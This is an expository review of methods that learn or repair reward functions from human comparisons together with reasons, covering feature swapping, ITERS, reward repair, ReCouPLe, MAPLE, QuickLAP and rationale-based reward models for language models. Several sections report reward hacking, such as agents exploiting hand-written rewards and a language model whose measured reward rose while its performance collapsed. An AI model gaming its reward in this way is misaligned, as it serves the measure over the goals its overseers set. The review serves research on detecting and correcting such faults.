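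The description in words creates new training data. Peng and colleagues give an example with two features, of which the first might be poison content. Let the second be strength of smell. The person prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and mentions only the poison. The system then swaps the two smells, keeps the verdict, and adds the result as a second pair. With weights w₁ for poison and w₂ for smell, the two pairs require:

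- (0, 1) over (10, 2), from the person: 10w₁ + w₂ < 0
- (0, 2) over (10, 1), generated: 10w₁ − w₂ < 0

A reward that ignores poison and penalises only smell, with weights (0, −1), satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two conditions together still allow some weight on smell, as long as it is less than ten times the weight on poison. But the Bradley-Terry loss over the two pairs is the same for w₂ and −w₂ and is lowest at w₂ = 0, so training drives the weight on smell to zero.

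If a person names one of six features, their answer can yield up to 31 new pairs. Peng and colleagues swap only values that occur in the original pair, because a feature that made no difference between these two mushrooms might matter between two others. The generated pairs can also break a spurious correlation. If the larger cube is always red in the data and the person chooses it "because it is larger", swapping the colours produces the missing case, a larger cube that isn't red.

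The method goes wrong if the person forgot to name a feature that matters to them. Suppose each unit of smell lowers the person's score by 5 points and each unit of poison lowers it by 1. The true totals are −5 and −20 for the original pair, and −10 and −15 for the generated one, so the generated verdict happens to be correct. Training on the two pairs still pulls the weight on smell to zero. If each unit of smell instead lowers the score by 20 points, the generated totals are −40 and −30, and the system trains on a verdict that the person would reject.

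In the car example, even a true reason can do this damage. The driver prefers stopping to driving on when a person and dogs are on the road, and explains, "because there was a dog". If each trajectory is described by whether the car drove on towards a pedestrian and whether it drove on towards a dog, stopping is (0, 0) and driving on is (1, 1). Swapping the values of the unmentioned pedestrian feature between the two trajectories creates a preference for (1, 0) over (0, 1). The system therefore learns that driving on towards a lone pedestrian is better than driving on towards a lone dog, when the driver meant only that a dog would have been reason enough to stop.

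Alternatively, the system can ask the person directly what is irrelevant. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes questions about which of two states better respects a particular feature, and equivalence queries that identify what should not affect that feature's importance. The system then doesn't have to guess what is irrelevant, but the person has to answer more questions.

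Another option is to make the inference less absolute. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and lists which parts of the robot's state matter. The training program adds random noise to each of the other parts and penalises any resulting change in the reward. If the list leaves out a feature that matters, demonstrations can outweigh the penalty, whereas deleting the feature would lose information the robot needs. However, the demonstrations must contain evidence about that feature. The car's recordings contain nothing that separates pedestrians from dogs, so they would not counteract the penalty.

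### What the mushroom and flight experiments tested

Peng and colleagues compared four kinds of training data: comparisons alone, comparisons with feature answers, comparisons with generated pairs, and all three together. The mushrooms had six features with three values each, and the true rewards depended on all six features, three, or just one. They scored each learned reward by the probability it assigned to the truly best mushroom. With perfect simulated answers, the full combination needed the fewest examples to become accurate, and comparisons alone did worst. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as one would expect, since the method then has the most irrelevant features to swap.

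The second task was choosing flights using eight features that covered price, airline, stops and arrival time. People in an earlier study had written the descriptions, which were untidy ("american or delta prefered", for instance). GPT-4 converted each one into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone.

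Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each of three kinds of query, and had each person answer 30 queries about mushrooms. Rewards trained on these answers showed the same pattern as in the simulations. The group that gave feature answers without descriptions found the task harder and more frustrating than the group that only compared mushrooms, and took longer. The group that gave both feature answers and descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison group on any of these measures. Oddly, this group had the most to do but reported less of a burden than the group that gave feature answers without descriptions. With 12 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that descriptions add no burden.

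The study also could not test the assumption about omissions. Participants received a written reward function, learned to calculate scores from it, and used it to answer. The function listed the relevant features, so participants had little chance to forget one. People who describe their own preferences have no such list, and may misreport their reasons or not know them.

### Correcting a hand-written reward by marking bad behaviour

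These methods learn a reward from scratch, but developers more often write a reward, see what goes wrong, and edit it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) aims to automate this cycle with a method called ITERS.

The agent first trains for a while on the hand-written reward. The system then shows the user ten of the agent's best trajectories according to the current reward, which is where exploitation of a fault is likely to appear. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection in one of three ways:

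- by naming a feature, such as the car's speed
- by pointing to the actions, such as repeated steering
- by writing a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week"

The system multiplies each marked stretch into 10,000 variants. It holds fixed whatever the explanation mentions, apart from slight noise on continuous values, and randomises everything else. A neural network trains on these variants to predict how many times the user has marked behaviour of this kind, and its prediction becomes a penalty:

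new reward = hand-written reward − λ × predicted number of markings

Training resumes with the new reward, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or a fixed number of rounds has passed. Each further marking increases the penalty. Adding a term to a reward is called reward shaping. This term has to change which behaviour is best, so it can't be one that cancels out along a trajectory.

The randomisation relies on the same inference as the swapped mushrooms. A user might object to weaving between lanes on an empty road and name the car's lane position as the reason. The variants would contain other vehicles in random places, so the network would also learn to penalise changing lanes to avoid a crash. The hand-written reward would still penalise the crash, and which penalty outweighs the other depends on λ.

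Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS in three environments, each with a deliberate omission in the reward.

| | Grid world | Highway | Shop inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the reward | Turning on the spot costs nothing, while each step forward does | No penalty for changing lanes | No cost for deliveries |
| Behaviour marked | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in a week |
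| Form of explanation | Actions | Feature (sideways position) | Rule |
| Average number of trajectories marked | 3 | 123 | 4 |

With a suitable λ, the agents in the grid world and the shop performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the highway, the agent's number of lane changes fell to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Gajcin and colleagues tracked lane changes there because the agents' total rewards were too close to tell apart. They attribute the large number of markings to the many ways a car can weave through traffic.

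A program supplied all the feedback, and it marked and explained the fault correctly every time. The researchers also chose λ by hand, and the results depended on its value. On the highway, 2 succeeded but 0.5 and 1 failed, and in the grid world 0.1 worked better than 0.2. A developer without the true reward would have to judge from behaviour alone whether λ was right. The experiments include no version of ITERS without explanations, so they show that marked behaviour plus explanations can repair these rewards, but not that the explanations were necessary.

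### Marking moments instead of features

All of these methods need features that a person can understand. *Tell me why* avoids this requirement by having the person choose between two short trajectories and then select the time steps that decided the choice.

To use these marks, the system adds up the absolute values of its reward's gradient at each step. The training loss has one term that fits the choices, one that pushes this sum up at the marked steps and down at the others, and one that favours explanations that involve few steps. The reward doesn't have to be linear. A mark gives less information than a named feature would. The dog and its owner cross the road at the same moment, so marking that moment doesn't show which of them mattered.

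The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots with a budget of 700 comparisons. Average performance during training was higher with the marks for all three, but the difference exceeded the statistical uncertainty only for the one-legged robot, Hopper. The robots eventually reached the same reward with or without marks, so the results are evidence that explanations can speed up learning, not that they can correct a wrong reward. The explanations came from a program rather than people. It applied an attribution method to a robot controller that had already learned the task, so the marks show which moments influenced an expert network, and people might mark quite different ones.

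### Repairing a reward without any explanation

Preferences without reasons may be enough to correct a faulty hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, that uses such preferences to train a neural network. The system keeps the hand-written reward and adds the network's output to it at every step.

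The method also needs a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and the person compares the agent's trajectories with those of the reference policy. If the agent has found a way to exploit the reward, the comparison is likely to reveal it.

A comparison that contradicts the reward can be fixed in two ways, by raising the reward of the preferred trajectory or by lowering that of the rejected one. The method favours lowering, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that the reward overvalues. The loss has three terms:

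- the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward
- a penalty on any correction to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks as the person does
- for the remaining pairs, a penalty on any correction to the preferred trajectory

The two penalties weaken as agreeing pairs accumulate, so the preferences can eventually override them. An invented example with four possible behaviours shows why the direction of the correction matters.

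| Behaviour | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C (reference policy) | 1 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 12 |

The agent starts with A, and the person prefers C. Raising C above 10 would make the agent copy the reference policy and stop there. Lowering A below 1 leaves B with the highest reward, so the agent moves to B, which is truly better than C. This one comparison has corrected most of the problem. In the next round the person prefers B to C, the hand-written reward already ranks B above C, and the penalty discourages any further change. The agent never tries D, which is best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. They prove that once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the preferences contain no errors and several other conditions hold. This doesn't guarantee that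 the agent achieves the intended objective. A version of the method with additional exploration has stronger guarantees, but it isn't practical in large environments, and the main experiments did not use it.

Those experiments used four environments from a reward-hacking benchmark by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022).

| Environment | What the hand-written reward leads to | Preferences per round |
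|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low, because the reward omits their political cost | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Cheap treatment at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway moves fast | 361 |
| Tomato watering | The agent stays at a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered | 361 |

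After two rounds, agents trained on the repaired reward earned substantially more true reward than those from any competing method in three of the four environments. In the fourth, the traffic task, they matched the best competitor, which learned a reward from scratch. They also outperformed the reference policy in all four. A random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, which suggests that the reference policy's role is to provide contrast. Replacing the three-term loss with the standard preference loss made results worse and less stable.

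The hand-written reward must contain some information about the goal. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random reward in the tomato task, the repair failed. In the insulin task, training a new agent for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's outcomes worse, so some exploitable error probably remained. The researchers simulated the preferences by adding noise to the true reward, and doubling that noise reduced performance in the tomato task. They say they used simulation partly because collecting so many preferences from human experts would cost too much, which makes the savings over learning from scratch less helpful in practice.

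These results weaken the case for explanations when a fault is visible in the agent's behaviour. All three ITERS faults are visible in this way, and comparisons with a reference policy might have repaired them too. Explanations may still reduce the number of judgements needed, since ITERS needed between 3 and 123 marked trajectories, while reward repair used hundreds or thousands of comparisons. But the tasks differed, and the simulated ITERS user always gave exactly the right explanation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method only with others that use no explanations, so the saving remains untested.

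Comparing the system with a reference policy still doesn't reveal faults that never show up in the available situations. The car's fault, for example, stays hidden if none of the streets has a lone dog. Swapping features creates the missing scene automatically, but the judgement attached to that scene depends on which features the person happened to mention.

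## Can reasons given in ordinary language correct a learned reward?

Most methods that learn from named features need a list of those features in advance, but a robot that learns from camera images doesn't have one. When a person says "because the cube is larger", the robot first has to find what in its data corresponds to "larger".

### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, represents the reason as the direction of a vector (a list of numbers) called ψ. A language model produces ψ from the reason and another vector, θ, from the task description. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A second network turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, and training changes only this network. The reward is φ·θ, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

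The reason's vector divides φ into two parts:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The first part is parallel to the reason and the second is perpendicular to it. Multiplying each part by θ gives two rewards, r∥ and r⊥, which add up to the total reward.

Suppose ψ = (1, 1) and θ = (2, 1), and early in training the network represents lifting the large red cube as φ = (4, 0). Then φ·ψ is 4 and ψ·ψ is 2, so the part of φ along the reason is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The remainder is (2, −2). Taking the dot product of each part with θ gives r∥ = 6 and r⊥ = 2.

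| Stage | Cube lifted | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | large red | (4, 0) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Early | small blue | (2, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Later | large red | (4, 2) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Later | small blue | (3, 1) | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The early network already ranks the pair correctly, so training on comparisons alone would change it little. But its preference comes entirely from r⊥, which is unrelated to the stated reason and may well encode colour. In the later network, the preference comes entirely from r∥, the part related to that reason.

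Three terms in the loss push the network from the first state to the second. One applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r∥ alone. This gives the person's choice a probability of 0.5 early on and 0.95 later. Another keeps r∥ below a set share of the total, so that the network doesn't squeeze everything it represents into the reason's direction. The remaining term controls r⊥, and it comes in two variants:

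- The equality variant penalises (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which is 4 in the early state and 0 in the later one.
- The inequality variant only pushes the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥, and also fits the total reward to the comparisons.

Like the pragmatic feature preferences of Peng and colleagues, the equality variant assumes that whatever the person left out had no effect on the choice. Given the explanation "because there was a dog", it would push the pedestrian's separate contribution to zero, while the inequality variant lets the pedestrian contribute, but less than the dog. The equality variant suits data in which a few recurring reasons explain most choices and the two trajectories are otherwise alike, while the inequality variant is better for messier data, where trajectories differ in many ways and one reason seldom explains the whole choice.

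In full, r∥ equals (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ψ·ψ, so a reason can affect the reward only to the extent that its vector overlaps with the task's. If the language model's vectors for the two were at right angles, r∥ would be zero for every trajectory, and training could not make the reason explain the choice. The cube tasks avoid this problem because their descriptions already mention the larger cube.

### Cubes with swapped colours

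These formulas don't force the direction ψ to represent size. If the larger cube were red in every training pair, the network could represent redness along ψ and still satisfy all three terms. Hwang and colleagues prevented this by training on several tasks together. The larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the placing and pushing tasks, but the reason given was "the cube is larger" in every task. Because the same vector had to fit choices of red cubes in some tasks and blue cubes in others, it could represent size but not colour.

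The table shows the share of test pairs that each reward ranked correctly after the researchers swapped the colours. The "extra score" method adapts the approach of Peng and colleagues by fitting a separate score to the reason, without splitting the trajectory's vector.

| Training method | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
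| Comparisons, each task separately | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Comparisons, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Reasons as an extra score | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

In the two-task setting, accuracy on the picking task rose from 0.54 with comparisons alone to 0.82 with reasons. Training on both tasks without reasons gave only 0.60, so the mixture of tasks can't account for most of the gain. But on the pulling task, the equality variant scored 0.860, below both the extra-score method's 0.913 and plain comparisons. The inequality variant helped little anywhere, as expected when a single reason governs every pair.

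Most of the improvement depended on the term that controls r⊥. When Hwang and colleagues removed it, mean accuracy in the two-task setting fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Keeping the reward from depending on other features seems to matter more than getting it to depend on size.

With camera images as input, the reward trained on comparisons alone ranked only 17% of the swapped picking pairs correctly, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on colour. The equality variant reached 71% when trained on two tasks and 96% when trained on four.

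Reasons take effort to write, so the researchers also tried supplying them for only some of the comparisons. Accuracy on picking was 0.783 with reasons on 25% of the pairs and 0.767 with reasons on half of them. When the researchers varied the wording by replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases for each task, including "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.867.

Another experiment tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. The researchers trained rewards on three simulated tasks in which a robot moves a puck, two of them with a wall in the way, and tested them on a fourth task that contributed no training comparisons. Some reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly", apply to both the old and new tasks. Accuracy on the new task rose from 0.547 with comparisons alone to 0.663 with the equality variant and 0.627 with the inequality variant. Even with the equality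 variant, the reward misranked about a third of the pairs. On one of the training tasks, both variants did worse than comparisons alone.

A program generated all the preferences and reasons from the known reward, and no people took part. In the puck tasks, that reward is a sum of named components. The program calculated how strongly each component favoured the preferred trajectory, then drew one at random as the reason, with the strongest most likely. The reasons were therefore sometimes secondary, as a person's might be, but they never contained errors from misunderstanding the task or forgetting the goal. The experiments show that mostly accurate reasons can break a correlation that the researchers planted, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or expensive. They suggest asking for a reason only where it would be most informative. Merker and colleagues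 similarly propose that the robot ask whether an uncertain feature matters before it requests demonstrations.

### Weighing a sentence against other evidence

ReCouPLe assumes that every reason is correct. A Bayesian method can instead treat a sentence as uncertain evidence, which the person's choices or actions may outweigh. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) does this with the same version of Bayes' rule as REVEALE, but uses ordinary language in place of feature attributions.

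In MAPLE, the reward is a weighted sum of named concepts. For a route planner these include speed, safety, scenery and nearby charging stations. The person first describes what they want, and a language model proposes several sets of weights. The person then compares pairs of routes and can explain each choice. A candidate set of weights w gets the probability

P(w | comparisons, language) ∝ P(comparisons | w) × P(w | language)

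The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choices. The second is e^(−βd), where d is the average distance between w and the language model's proposals and β sets how much to trust them.

Suppose β is 2 and one candidate lies at an average distance of 0.2 from the proposals, while another lies at 1.0. The language factors are 0.67 and 0.14, so the first candidate starts out about five times as probable. If the person then makes a choice to which the first candidate gives a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9, the products are 0.07 and 0.12. The second candidate is now more probable, because this one clear choice outweighs the language model's interpretation of the instruction.

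The language model also helps to choose the questions. The system ranks pairs of trajectories by how uncertain it is about the answer, and the language model picks the first pair on the list that it predicts the person can judge, based on their earlier remarks about difficult questions. With a long enough list, this works better than taking the top question only if the language model's rate of correctly accepting answerable questions and its rate of correctly rejecting unanswerable ones add up to more than 1. A small model, Mistral-7B, did not meet this condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and raised the share of answerable questions in the route task from 43% to 58%. Questions drawn at random were answerable more often, at 64%. The pairs that the system is uncertain about tend to be close calls, which people also find hard to judge.

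Mahmud and colleagues compared MAPLE with Bayesian REX, which learns from comparisons alone, on route planning with real map data and on a simulated household robot. After five rounds of feedback in the household task, accuracy on unseen trajectories was 0.82 for Bayesian REX and 0.92 for MAPLE with Mistral-7B. The resulting behaviour's penalty exceeded the lowest possible by 1.40 for Bayesian REX and 0.67 for MAPLE with Mistral-7B. The excess was 3.90 for MAPLE with GPT-4o mini, because that model proposed badly wrong weights for some instructions and five comparisons were too few to correct them. With more comparisons, Bayesian REX's accuracy approached MAPLE's.

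These results are more informative about instructions than about reasons. The direction of MAPLE's weights was nearly right from the start and barely changed as feedback came in, even though the simulated person sometimes explained their choices. The initial instruction had probably supplied most of the useful information. A program played the person in all the experiments, and the paper leaves studies with real users to future work.

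### A remark that interprets a nudge

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses what a person says while steering a semi-autonomous car to interpret the steering. Steering alone can be ambiguous, because moving away from traffic cones may also take the car closer to a puddle. A system that learns only from the steering then lowers its estimate of how much the person cares about avoiding puddles.

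One call to a language model picks out the features that the remark concerns. A second call proposes a shift μ in each feature's weight, along with a level of confidence. Both calls also receive the change that the steering made to each feature, Δ. The system then changes each weight by

(σ²Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here σ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large for features the remark is not about, so their weights change little.

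In an invented example, the person steers one unit farther from the cones (Δ = 1) and one unit closer to a puddle (Δ = −1). "Stay away from the cones" is specific, so for the cones let σ² = 0.1, μ = 2 and Λ = 1. For the puddle, which the remark doesn't mention, let σ² = 10, μ = 0 and Λ = 100. "Careful!" could refer to either, so let both features have σ² = 10, μ = 0 and Λ = 1.

| Feedback | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight |
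|---|---|---|
| Steering only | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Steering and "Stay away from the cones" | +1.91 | −0.01 |
| Steering and "Careful!" | +0.91 | −0.91 |

The specific remark prevents the false inference about puddles. The vague one changes almost nothing, and the system falls back on the ambiguous steering.

Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 simulations on four stretches of road, with six remarks ranging from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." They measured error as the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both to the same length. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with steering alone, 0.30 when the remark only selected which weights could change, and 0.08 with the full method. Language alone did nearly as well as the combination, with the two errors at 0.202 and 0.206 on the most complex road.

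Fifteen people, aged 22 to 35 and recruited around a university campus, taught a simulated car with steering alone, speech alone, and both together. The combination produced a significantly smaller error than either one, and participants ranked it first overall. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to no feature in the reward, so in those cases the system had to rely on the steering. Participants found the combined method more understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The paper also reports that they found it more collaborative, with p = 0.048, but its test statistic (F = 2.714, with 2 and 28 degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = 0.08.

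This is the only one of the three methods with evidence from human speech. But the researchers first showed each participant the ideal driving behaviour and asked them to teach it, so the study tests whether people can convey an assigned goal.

### Reasons in preference data for language models

Preference data for language models usually consists of a question, two answers and a verdict. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a written reason to each verdict. They built on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is instead proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable training has made it. With reasons, the loss becomes

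total loss = comparison loss − γ × log P(reason | question, preferred answer, rejected answer)

The comparison loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, and γ sets the weight of the reasons. The second term trains the model to explain why the preferred answer is better. Unlike ReCouPLe, this method does not use the reasons to constrain the reward directly. They can influence the reward only because the same network learns both tasks.

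In one dataset, ordinary training needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training with reasons needed 3,000 and eventually won more than 66%. It also made answers less than a fifth as long on average, which Just and colleagues link to reasons that praised conciseness. A model trained with the reasons shuffled among the pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the proper reasons, and a model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. These comparisons show that the content of the reasons matters, but they don't show whether bad reasons are worse than none.

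Language models wrote these reasons after seeing the verdicts, and in the main experiments the researchers then trained the same model that had written them. Such reasons are only plausible accounts and don't show why a particular person preferred an answer. They may still help by directing training towards qualities that people commonly value. In the main comparisons, the test questions came from the same datasets as the training data. Just and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark for following instructions, and a trivia test, on which accuracy was one or two percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

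More recent work gives the reason a larger role. A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them, and developers usually train it by rewarding correct choices. With only two answers to choose from, the model often chooses correctly even when its critique is poor. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with those human annotators wrote for the HelpSteer3 dataset. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a small specialised model's.

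Bad reasons behind correct verdicts can matter a great deal when a reward model is used to train another model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model separately with two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. One trained model kept improving. The other reward-hacked: its performance collapsed while its measured reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3, the reward model behind the collapse had given reasons that did not match the reference for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other reward model.

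Lai and colleagues then rewarded a critique only if its verdict was correct and it identified the decisive points in a reference reason. Language models trained with the larger resulting reward model averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone. With the smaller reward model, the average rose from 57.6 to 59.7, but the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 30.3 to 26.9. Across a handful of reward models, the trained language model's performance had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were correct for matching reasons, but below 0.4 with accuracy alone. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and judged the matches in these evaluations, so the measure reflects agreement with that model as well as with people.

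*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about human reasons. The researchers used GPT-5 to split the annotators' reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points. They then rewarded a model for making the right choice and matching those points, with more reward if it listed the matched points first. The larger model reached 87.1% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% when trained on verdicts alone, and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning, compared with 75.7%. A language model trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% with the verdict-only reward model.

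In the same study, training on verdicts alone raised the share of the model's stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. That share fell to nearly zero when the reward included human reasons. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its critiques.

Few preference datasets contain human reasons, so researchers have tried to stretch the ones that exist. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an additional model to predict how well a critique would match a human's, and used its predictions where no human had written one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a model to produce a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's score is

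2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e count the matched, missing and incorrect points. With three matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The score adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct. If every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict, the reward model sees the marked checklist, though not the correct answer, and tries again. Li and colleagues used human critiques for 12,000 pairs and only verdicts for another 48,000. Their method improved on verdict-only training, and on the earlier method of predicting matches, across seven benchmarks and two base models.

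Most of these gains are on standard tests. RM-Bench comes closest to the swapped cubes, because it checks whether differences in style mislead a reward model. Training a language model against a reward also produces a distribution shift, so the better results after training are some evidence of robustness. But the improvement in agreement with human reasons carried over poorly. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments, agreement rose by 12.1 percentage points over the untrained model on HelpSteer3, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing judged by different annotators. Training on verdicts alone lowered agreement on creative writing by 7.1 points, so the main benefit of including reasons there was to prevent a decline.

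A more direct test would train a reward model on pairs in which the better answer is always longer, then test it on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this kind of problem without asking people for reasons. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, and the method generates pairs that differ in one of these qualities, along with pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and count as ties. The resulting reward models were up to 5.4% more accurate on a standard benchmark and held up better on reWordBench, which tests reward models on altered versions of their inputs. This method can remove a cue that hardly anyone wants a reward to follow, such as length for its own sake, but it can't recover a preference particular to one person, because that person never gave a reason.

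## Can explanations find and repair faults in the reward models of language models?

A language model's reward model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers through the Bradley-Terry formula, which doesn't include the reason for the preference. If the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, a reward model that gives it 2 extra points for accuracy fits the pair as well as one that gives it 2 extra points for length. The trained model returns a single number, which doesn't show which feature produced it.

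Some reward models score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, but the scores don't show why an answer received them. Reading the preference data would not reveal every fault either, so finding faults requires testing the reward model itself. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* compares ten openly available reward models and finds that they favour different human values depending on which language model they were built from.

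### Editing an answer to see what moves the score

REVEALE could report a weight for each feature because its simulated worlds had only a few features. Text has no short list of features, but it is possible to change one quality of an answer and see how the score changes. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this with 15 fixed attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the higher-scoring answer to make it worse and the lower-scoring answer to make it better. If an edit reverses which answer scores higher, the attribute probably mattered to the original ranking.

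One prompt asks for advice about school exams. Making the better answer vague lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the other answer. Making it encourage cheating lowers its score below the other answer's. The reward model's choice between these two answers therefore depends more on harmlessness than on helpfulness.

Such edits can show that two reward models agree for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different training data on a request to identify the owner of a phone number. Both gave the higher score to the answer that withheld private information. The older model reversed its choice when that answer was made less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The newer one did so only after edits to the answer's sensitivity and informativeness, which suggests that its choice depended more on privacy. But the newer model also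 had faults. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, it scored the refusal higher after disrespectful language was added.

This method can find only faults that fit the list, and it needs 30 edited answers to explain one new pair. Jiang and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the edited answers, but leave this to future work.

### Training a model to explain the scores

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, replace the fixed list with a language model, the explainer, that describes in its own words what a reward model responds to. They train it in four steps:

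1. The explainer receives a prompt, two answers, and the information that the reward model scored one of them higher. It writes short descriptions of behaviours that the higher-scoring answer shows and the other lacks.
2. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited answers. A description passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
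4. Direct preference optimisation makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions like those that passed, and less likely to write ones like those that failed.

The explainer first learns the format from descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. The feedback stage then uses another 4,000 pairs. After training, the explainer can describe a new pair without any edits.

One prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the description to test is that the answer addresses the question directly before giving context. Opening the weaker answer with a statement that cattle cannot fly raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving that statement to the end of the better answer's explanation lowered that answer's score from 7.06 to 5.75, so the description passed the test.

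The example also shows how an edit can change more than it should. The new opening was meant to make the weaker answer more direct, but it also made it clearer, because the original had muddled the facts by mentioning that cattle have wings. The reward model may have responded to the clarity. The test sets no minimum for the change in score. In another example, a removal passed because the score fell by 0.31, from 4.63 to 4.31.

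He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions for each. The table gives the results for one reward model, FsfairX, and the explainer that did best on it. The last column shows how often a separate language model correctly identified the higher-scoring answer when given only a description and the two answers.

| Source of the descriptions | Passed addition | Passed removal | Passed both | Identified the higher-scoring answer |
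|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer before feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer after feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped for all three reward models and all three explainers in the study. But the best result was 48.4%, so even the best explainer's descriptions failed at least one of the edits more than half the time. The last two columns measure different things, because a description can be correct about how two answers differ, and so identify the higher-scoring one, even when that difference is not what caused the higher score.

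### Turning explanations into corrective data

To find faults, He and colleagues ran the trained explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a description only if it passed both edits and came from a pair on which the reward model's preference differed from the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged similar descriptions and removed unsuitable ones.

For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected faults: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, adding neighbouring topics, assertive wording, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Some of the differences are tiny. One example of assertive wording only changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy". All six come from disagreements within 50 pairs, so the search may well have missed others.

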